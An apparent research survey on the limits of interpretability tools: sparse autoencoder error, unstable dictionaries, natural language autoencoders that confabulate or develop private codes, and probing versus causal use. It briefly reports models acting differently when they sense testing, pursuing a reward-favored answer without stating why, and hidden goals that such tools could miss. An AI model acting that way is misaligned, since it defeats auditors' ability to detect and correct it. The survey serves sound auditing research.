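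This evidence doesn't settle whether the error in real models levels off as SAEs get wider. At 62 of the 68 layers, Google released SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a floor. The fits at the other six layers do show floors, which are higher where curvature and dimension are higher. Training budgets also differed between widths, so some of the apparent slowdown could come from training. Zaher and colleagues claim just that extra width reduces the error "only slowly" over the sizes people can train.

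If curvature accounts for much of the error, much of what remains unexplained is fine detail about things the dictionary already covers. The ten latents for line length, for example, could give the approximate length and still leave an error along the curve. A larger dictionary might then recover few of Olah's missing features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model SAEs as dividing their latents among such curved shapes, and ask whether this could make the dark matter problem worse. An SAE could keep using new latents to cover a common curve more finely, because that reduces the error more than finding a rare feature does.

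### Whether the model uses what SAEs miss

If the remainder were useless to the model, adding it back wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activation with *ĥ* plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more for its size. So the nonlinear error is about as important per unit of size, even if it consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes, because removing a mistake helps the model just as supplying a missing feature does.

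That rule of thumb holds within one family of SAEs. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained on Pythia-1.4B activations after subtracting a component that a linear map can predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced activations at several layers at once.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. On average, the reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, and Gurnee called their errors pathological. The gap varied widely from token to token, though, and many reconstructions changed the predictions no more than the random points did.

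SAE errors had looked unusually harmful largely because they were compared with random directions. Engels and colleagues recount that Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, used the difference between two real activations as the baseline instead, and the errors no longer stood out. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random direction mostly points along combinations the model never encounters, and small steps in that direction have little effect on the model. The difference between two real activations consists of things the model represents. SAE errors therefore disturb the model about as much as real content does, which is reassuring about SAEs but is evidence against calling the errors noise.

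Error nodes also affect a model's behavior. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Marks and colleagues on subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. About 100 latents and other nodes explained most of the model's behavior on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This is a success for SAEs, but removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits the researchers interpreted were also smaller, with a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means a circuit reproduces the whole behavior.

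Some of the best evidence about what looks like noise comes from the latents that SAEs learn. These latents are supposed to be rarely active, but SAEs also learn dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Dense latents are hard to interpret, and some researchers considered them a by-product of training and tried to eliminate them by adding a penalty. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested that idea at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They erased the directions covered by dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, which learned very few dense latents. When they instead erased the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The density is therefore a property of the activations, not of the training procedure.

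Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes a single line. Sun and colleagues found pairs that track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and single latents that promote next words beginning with a given letter. Another group lies in directions that the model's final matrix maps almost to zero, so changing the activation along them has almost no direct effect on any token's score. But removing one of these directions made the model's predictions noticeably more confident.

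The effect probably works through a step that rescales the activation to a standard size before the final matrix multiplies it. Because the total size is fixed, a large component in a direction the matrix ignores shrinks the other components, which flattens the predictions. When Sun and colleagues froze the rescaling, most of the effect disappeared. Other latents in the group had almost no effect on confidence, and the researchers have explained less than half of all dense latents. Some of the rest may be mixtures of several sparse features.

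A sparse method is badly placed to capture signals of this sort. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a limit for an idealized case in which a signal spreads evenly over *k* perpendicular directions and the SAE may use only *K* latents at a time. The share it recovers is at most on the order of

*K* log *k* / *k*

For 50 active latents and 2,000 directions, the SAE would capture about a fifth, ignoring constant factors. It would leave the other four fifths in its error even if the model relied on all of it.

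### The objection that activations are not a list of features

One pair of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B seems to stand for casino facts and the search for a buyer in one document, and for healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along pairs like this and asked a second model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the second model couldn't tell in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, but in 53–80% when they came from other documents. These directions may represent whatever the current topic is, in which case no fixed label would be right.

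Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more general doubt about labels in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but disputes the stronger view that a big enough catalogue of directions, each with one meaning, would completely describe the model.

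Part of the argument is about what to count as a feature. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately, using six directions. An SAE with more latents than it needs may learn nine, one for each combination, which would overcount the model's features. Olah's estimate could overcount in the same way, because a model that can answer questions about a street corner may combine what it represents about the two streets, without having a feature for the corner. A direction may also have a role in the computation that doesn't correspond to anything in the text, like a loop counter in a computer program. Researchers then couldn't label it correctly from the passages where it is active, however carefully they worked.

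Smith's deeper point, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of how its parts interact, with no internal statement of the rule. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a search through many continuations favored it, and the reason may not be written down anywhere inside the program. Goals could work this way too. Animals behave in ways that spread their genes, mostly without representing that aim.

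Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula can predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly from the activation itself. This is some evidence that activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular features, because such sums should have this property. But it doesn't show whether all of the model's knowledge and goals appear in its activations as features, which is the claim Smith doubts.

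In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been bolder and called the hypothesis wrong. Smith also thinks the field has since moved away from the hypothesis and now treats SAEs more as a tool for exploration. The objection doesn't rule out that use, because an auditor's discovery of a direction that represents deception is still valid if the catalogue is incomplete. The objection applies to the inference that a model is safe because the catalogue contains nothing bad, which requires the catalogue to be complete.

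### From "unexplained" to "noise" or "dangerous"

To dismiss the remainder as noise, a researcher has to show that the model behaves the same without it on the inputs that matter. The evidence suggests that the SAE error as a whole does affect behavior, since restoring either part of it improves predictions and removing error nodes breaks circuits. Some components of the error may still be inert, but a researcher would have to isolate and test each one. A weak direct effect on the output isn't enough to establish that a component is inert, because the directions that regulate confidence have weak direct effects but still influence the output.

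The inference that the remainder may be dangerous is harder to refute, because nobody can rule out a hidden goal in a vector that nobody has described, but that also makes it less informative. Every SAE leaves an error on every model, including harmless ones, so an auditor can't tell from the existence of an error whether a particular model is dangerous. The error's effect on loss doesn't help much either, since most of what a model needs to predict ordinary text is harmless.

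To test whether the error *e* hides dangerous information, researchers would need a model with a known hidden goal. They could train one probe for the goal on the reconstruction *ĥ* and another on *e*, and see whether *e* contains information that *ĥ* lacks. They could then run the model on *ĥ* alone and check whether the bad behavior disappears. If it does, they would need a control, because using a reconstruction damages the model in general and might remove the behavior by accident. Adding the difference between two real activations, scaled to the size of *e*, would be a fairer control than adding random noise.

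Smith describes a kind of goal that would exist only in how a model's parts interact over many steps. An SAE could get a perfect result on this test, reconstructing every activation exactly, and still have no latent for such a goal.

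## Whether a good reconstruction is a true explanation

Smith objected that a tool could reconstruct every activation exactly and still miss a goal. A good reconstruction can also mislead if the explanation behind it is false. Anthropic counts an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". If that is also a test of truth, any description that lets someone rebuild an activation is a correct account of what the model represents.

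A description might allow a good reconstruction while explaining little, just as a library's call number lets anyone find a book but gives little information about its contents. Still, it would be surprising if someone could rebuild thousands of numbers from a description that was mostly wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If good scores showed that an SAE had found what a model learned, SAEs trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations of the original and randomized models. A language model wrote labels for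 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, they gave a language model the label and passages with some tokens marked, and asked which of the marked tokens activate the latent.

In the largest model, the label scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. Reconstruction was often similar too. The label scores differed more in the small models. The test could give bad scores. Label scores fell to near chance when the researchers ran the trained model with a new random embedding for each token every time it appeared.

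A random network can have interpretable latents because text is sparse before any model processes it, in that most words and topics are absent from most passages. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where only a few of the strengths in *z* are above zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

which has the same sparse strengths along new directions, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it.

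A label such as "the word *average*" may therefore be true of a random network, because the activation does contain the word's identity. Someone with the full-coverage aim could accept that label. The functional aim depends more on whether an SAE has found something the model learned to compute, and high scores don't show that. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and one of their measures did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

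### Dictionaries that disagree

If a close reconstruction picked out the model's real features, two SAEs that reconstruct equally well should have much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent with a unique partner in the other SAE, using the pairing with the highest average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

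By this standard, the two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and the two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher for SAEs of an older design, which penalizes total activity instead of fixing the number of active latents. Massive activations also cause some disagreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

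The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. When the reconstructions were patched into Gemma-2-2B, the model's predictions were only modestly worse than with the reference SAEs at 5 million tokens, and generally very close from 25 million upwards. The latents took much longer to converge. BatchTopK, in the table, fixes the average number of active latents.

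| Training tokens | Latents shared with reference, BatchTopK | Latents shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even these figures may overstate how much independently trained SAEs agree. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, two barely similar latents are paired, and both are number 2,782 in their dictionaries. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case they would probably agree more than independent runs do.

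*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), offers a partial defense of SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and matched latents across runs by decoder direction alone. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Unstable latents are active less often, so to make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents' labels mostly described surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

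The unstable latents from different runs also covered much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed. So the subspace an SAE identifies may be real even if the choice of directions within it is arbitrary. This makes the disagreement between runs less worrying for people who study a model's typical behavior. Auditors have more reason for caution, because one dictionary might lack a latent for deception that another has. Gerasimov and colleagues measured average damage, which understates the importance of latents for such rare behaviors.

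### How natural language autoencoders work

With an SAE, someone writes the labels after training, so a false label could be the labeler's mistake. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool used in the rabbit experiment, makes the words part of the reconstruction, so if a good reconstruction ever guaranteed a true explanation, it should do so with an NLA.

An NLA works on one layer of a target model, which stays frozen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually chose a layer about two thirds of the way through. They first scale each activation to a length of 1, so the explanation only has to capture its direction. Two more copies of the model then do the work:

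1. The *verbalizer* gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
2. The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer under study. It gets the passages but not the activation. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*, at the original one.

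Unmodified copies can't do this. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" there. Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activation, so its lists were guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce each list from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

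Reinforcement learning comes next. For each activation *h*, the verbalizer writes a description and earns a reward that rises as the squared error falls:

reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn high rewards. It relies on rewards because the error can't flow back through a choice of words, so ordinary gradient training doesn't work for the verbalizer. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions to make better guesses. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

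The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a true explanation, though the two may still go together in an NLA that starts from sensible guesses.

### How many of the claims are true

Claims about the text a model was processing are easy to check, while most claims about its thoughts can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 into separate claims and judge each one against the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text, as when the NLA named a specific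 chronicle that a passage on Korean historical records didn't mention.

As the FVE rose, the explanations became more informative on tests where a judge predicts facts about the text or the model's behavior from the explanation alone. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. This is puzzling because removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the verbalizer should have learned to make fewer false claims.

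In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models also produce explanations that are useful but contain false claims. A judge given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time, yet the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the explanations' claims.

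An explanation can allow a good reconstruction and still be false, because a false claim may carry the right kind of information. For example, one source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name. The explanation contains three invented "actual" or "real" names instead, but a reader would still correctly guess that the text is about someone's real name.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects both rose with FVE. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96 during training. This shows that FVE is not a guide to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that better reconstruction *causes* more falsehood, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

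These figures probably understate how much the explanations get right about the model. In the rabbit experiment, the couplet's first line never mentions a rabbit, so a judge who sees only that line would call a claim about a rabbit unsupported. But the steering experiment suggests the model was planning to use the word.

### An NLA that started from falsehoods

In 2026, researchers ran a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much the warm start matters. They used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the documents. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, against 0.75 for Anthropic's version. They then changed what Claude wrote for the warm start and kept the rest of the training the same.

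In one version they ended every description with Cato's line that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the line, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, or 12% of the run. In another version Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, which should be harder to remove. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The likely reason is that explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor.

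This is good news for NLAs, because it means training can remove a bias unrelated to the activation. But it doesn't cover falsehoods that are related to the activation. In the third version, the researchers asked Claude to work out the real features of each snippet and then write related nonsense. For a snippet about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

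To compare the results, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the text. The researchers call a claim that fits the text *plausible* rather than *true*, because it can still be wrong about the model.

| | Ordinary warm start | Warm start on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
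| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up reconstructing almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also cut the ordinary NLA's rate of plausible claims by almost two thirds. The two final FVEs alone give no reason to trust one NLA's explanations more than the other's.

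One reason is that most of the text hardly matters to the reconstructor. An explanation for this model usually has three paragraphs, the last of which describes the final token. Earlier work found that deleting the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely changes it. In the replication, an NLA trained only on last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Even when Claude was writing nonsense, it almost always quoted the final word correctly. For a text that broke off at "exer", both NLAs quoted "exer" and made up most of the rest. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

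The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims, so the problem may be less severe in large models. But that NLA's FVE is about 0.61, lower than either NLA's in the table, which is further evidence that FVE doesn't track accuracy.

### What the reconstructor responds to

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each one with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing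 the explanations did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the general subject, and most of the details can be wrong without lowering it much.

The verbalizer and reconstructor may also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes made from templates, so the true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. For example, a verbalizer could write "mirror" whenever the scene contained a lamp, and the reconstructor could learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". A reconstructor trained separately wouldn't have learned this code. When Dingeto used one, the dependence on coded wording fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

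Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so a code based on odd phrasing or word order is unlikely. This is weaker evidence against a code like Dingeto's, because translating a word like "mirror" into French preserves its meaning. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

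Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true claim. Let *H* be an activation of length 1 that fits an explanation *z*, and let *μ*(*z*) be the average of all such activations. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest average error any reconstructor can achieve with a guess of length 1 is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), so its average is zero. The true statement "the activation is horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of the other two is still zero. The statement therefore doesn't lower the best possible reconstruction error, and the verbalizer gets no reward for making it.

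To fix this, Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that uses the explanation to remove noise from a copy of the activation. The noisy copy often shows which end of the horizontal line is more likely, so an explanation that the activation is horizontal now helps reconstruct it. On three open models, this method kept most of the gain in usefulness and lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%. Most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't require explanations to be true either.

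### Reading for themes and checking by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for themes rather than taking them literally, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and treat the result as a hypothesis to confirm by other methods. In their data, recurring claims were more likely to be true, as were claims about themes.

The approach has worked in practice. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. Many details in the explanations were wrong, but the repeated mentions of the language led the researchers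 to the cause. NLAs have also helped an automated auditor find a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this advice works best where auditors need it least, because researchers can check a guess about ordinary behavior against training data but have no record of a production model's hidden goals. They distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes its role. Suppose an explanation links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false without affecting the score.

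Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested is a good example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and steered the model toward or away from this awareness. The explanations then generally mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it could represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. This is a fair criticism of the word "belief", but it matters less to an auditor who only wants a warning that the model may behave differently outside the test.

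One proposed remedy is to test the explanation against the model's behavior. An auditor would change the doubtful part of the explanation and compare the reconstructions made from the original and edited versions. If the reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that part. If they differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and check whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

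Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run a similar test. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no instruction to pick an odd number, so the explanation seems to have captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. But the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

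## Information that is present but not used

An accurate description of an activation may not help predict what the model will do, because later layers might not use the information it describes. Researchers have found many apparent cases of unused information, but some are less convincing on inspection, because it is much harder to show that a model doesn't use something than to show that it does.

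### Carried, decodable, used and inert

An activation *h* carries information about a property *Z*, such as the tense of the main verb, if someone who knew *h* would be less uncertain about *Z*. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

An activation *h* carries information about *Z* if H(*Z* | *h*) is less than H(*Z*), where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* over some set of inputs and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *h*. This condition is so weak that nobody could explain everything an activation carries. The model computes *h* from the text, so if no two texts give exactly the same activation, *h* carries everything about the text, including the number of vowels in it, in the same sense that an encrypted letter carries its contents.

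The word "decodable" adds a reader. *Z* is decodable from *h* if a probe of a stated kind, usually a linear one, predicts *Z* better than some baseline on inputs it wasn't trained on. The choice of baseline matters. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, for example, so a probe can do well on part of speech just by recognizing the word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measured only what the activation adds to a baseline *B*, such as the word's embedding before any context:

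gain = (best probe's loss given *B*) − (best probe's loss given *B* and *h*)

By this measure, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

For a given output and set of inputs, a model *uses* the information *h* carries about *Z* if editing that information, and little else, changes the output more than a comparable control edit does. Information is inert if it can be decoded but none of the edits researchers tried measurably changed the outputs they examined.

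One well-controlled edit can show that a model uses a piece of information, but no number of edits that have no effect can show that the model never uses it, because a different edit, input or output might have revealed an effect. A claim that information is unused therefore means little without a list of the edits, inputs and outputs that the researchers tested.

### Whether unused information counts as representation

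Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean something narrower. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an imagined example involving BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words. BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if something inside BERT stands for the word's part of speech and got it wrong. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

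- *Information*: the activations bear information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition. To test whether a model uses information about a property, she proposes editing the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. The edit must affect every plausible probe because nobody knows which of them reads the property in a similar way to the later layers.

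The criteria fit several philosophical theories, and Harding's main example is Nicholas Shea's. In Shea's theory, a component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs a function it acquired through selection or learning. Information the system doesn't use doesn't help explain its performance, so it doesn't count as representation under this theory.

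*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an older, more permissive tradition that closely ties representing something to carrying information about it, as a thermometer carries information about temperature. On that account, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. But activations carry so much information that, without further conditions, the account would imply that a language model represents the number of vowels in its prompt. Requiring that the model use the information is one way to rule this out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes a similar condition in its criteria for saying that a model has beliefs.

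*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The same activations might represent tense when a model translates but not when it sorts reviews. This is a real drawback for a theory of representation, but it is a useful reminder to auditors that a model's behavior on the tasks in an audit may not reveal what it uses elsewhere.

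If representation requires use, "everything a model represents" already excludes information the model doesn't use. Explaining everything it represents would then mean explaining what it uses across all its tasks, and the full-coverage and functional aims would differ only in how many tasks and inputs they cover. The full-coverage aim is a separate position only if it concerns what activations *contain*. Activations contain far too much information to list, so this has to mean something like everything decodable, and what is decodable depends on which decoders are allowed.

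### Removing what a probe finds

By 2020, researchers had good evidence that models encode information their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then fitted a probe for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network's training data had included both tenses. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

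Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for that type of network fell to 61%. But the networks encoded some information even without pretrained embeddings. In artificial data, they encoded a property well above chance even when it varied randomly with respect to the task.

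In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about a property from BERT's final activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, used a projection to remove the classifier's directions from the activations, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

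| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

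Phrase boundaries are the clearest case here of information that BERT represents but doesn't use. A probe can detect them fairly well, but BERT performs very slightly better without them. Part of speech, by contrast, clearly matters. The first row is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the model, although six is a small sample.

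The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. In the experiment above, it could, so it mostly had to repeat the word. Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word hidden, which is how BERT was trained. Accuracy then fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and 56.2% without phrase ends, slightly below the random controls. Deleting the same information from the middle layers lowered accuracy the most. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier, in which case the information in the final layer is left over.

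### Decodable in one place and used in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what affects its output. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and in the standard design the model answers from CLS alone. They trained a 12-layer model to count up to ten black shapes, until it made no mistakes. Then, for pairs of images with different numbers of shapes, they patched activations from one image into the other, one layer at a time. They also fitted linear probes to read the total count from a single token.

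| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch containing an object | Count weakly decodable; patching changes the answer | Count over 90% decodable; patching does nothing |
| CLS | Count over 90% decodable; patching does nothing | Count over 90% decodable; patching changes the answer |

Huang and Chang copied an object's middle-layer activation from an image with two objects into an image with only that object. The model then answered "two", although the object was identical in both images, so the activation must have held some information about the rest of the first image. It didn't hold the exact count, though. When they copied one object's activation from a four-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose only to two, which fits the probe's poor accuracy.

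In two of the four cells, information appears to be present but unused, and both cases have fairly ordinary explanations. The model's design explains why the object tokens have no influence after the last layer, since no later computation uses them. For CLS in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing new information into it from the object tokens, which could overwrite the patched values. The model may well use the count in CLS but also hold elsewhere the information needed to compute it.

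Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked at a case closer to what auditors do. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used an existing probe that reads from the activations whether a statement is true. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. To find out which parts of its signal the model uses, they split the probe's score with an SAE. If *w* is the probe's weight vector and latent *i* has strength *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, then

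*w* · *h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by alignment with the probe, |*w* · *d*ᵢ|, and separately by how much a small change in each latent's strength affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers changed.

| Latents removed | Answers changed |
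|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting strength | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing a larger set of 54 latents that ranked high in both lists changed 27% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the latents best aligned with a probe mostly act as readouts and don't drive the model.

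The paper's title claims more than its results show. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the information it decodes does affect behavior. The most effective set of latents in the table also came from the probe, once the researchers accounted for how active each latent is. A latent can align perfectly with a probe but be barely active on the tested inputs, so removing it has little effect. The results also come from one model and one layer, and the gap narrowed when the researchers chose latents on half the statements and tested them on the rest (12.2% for latents high in both rankings against 8.5% for those high only in the probe's).

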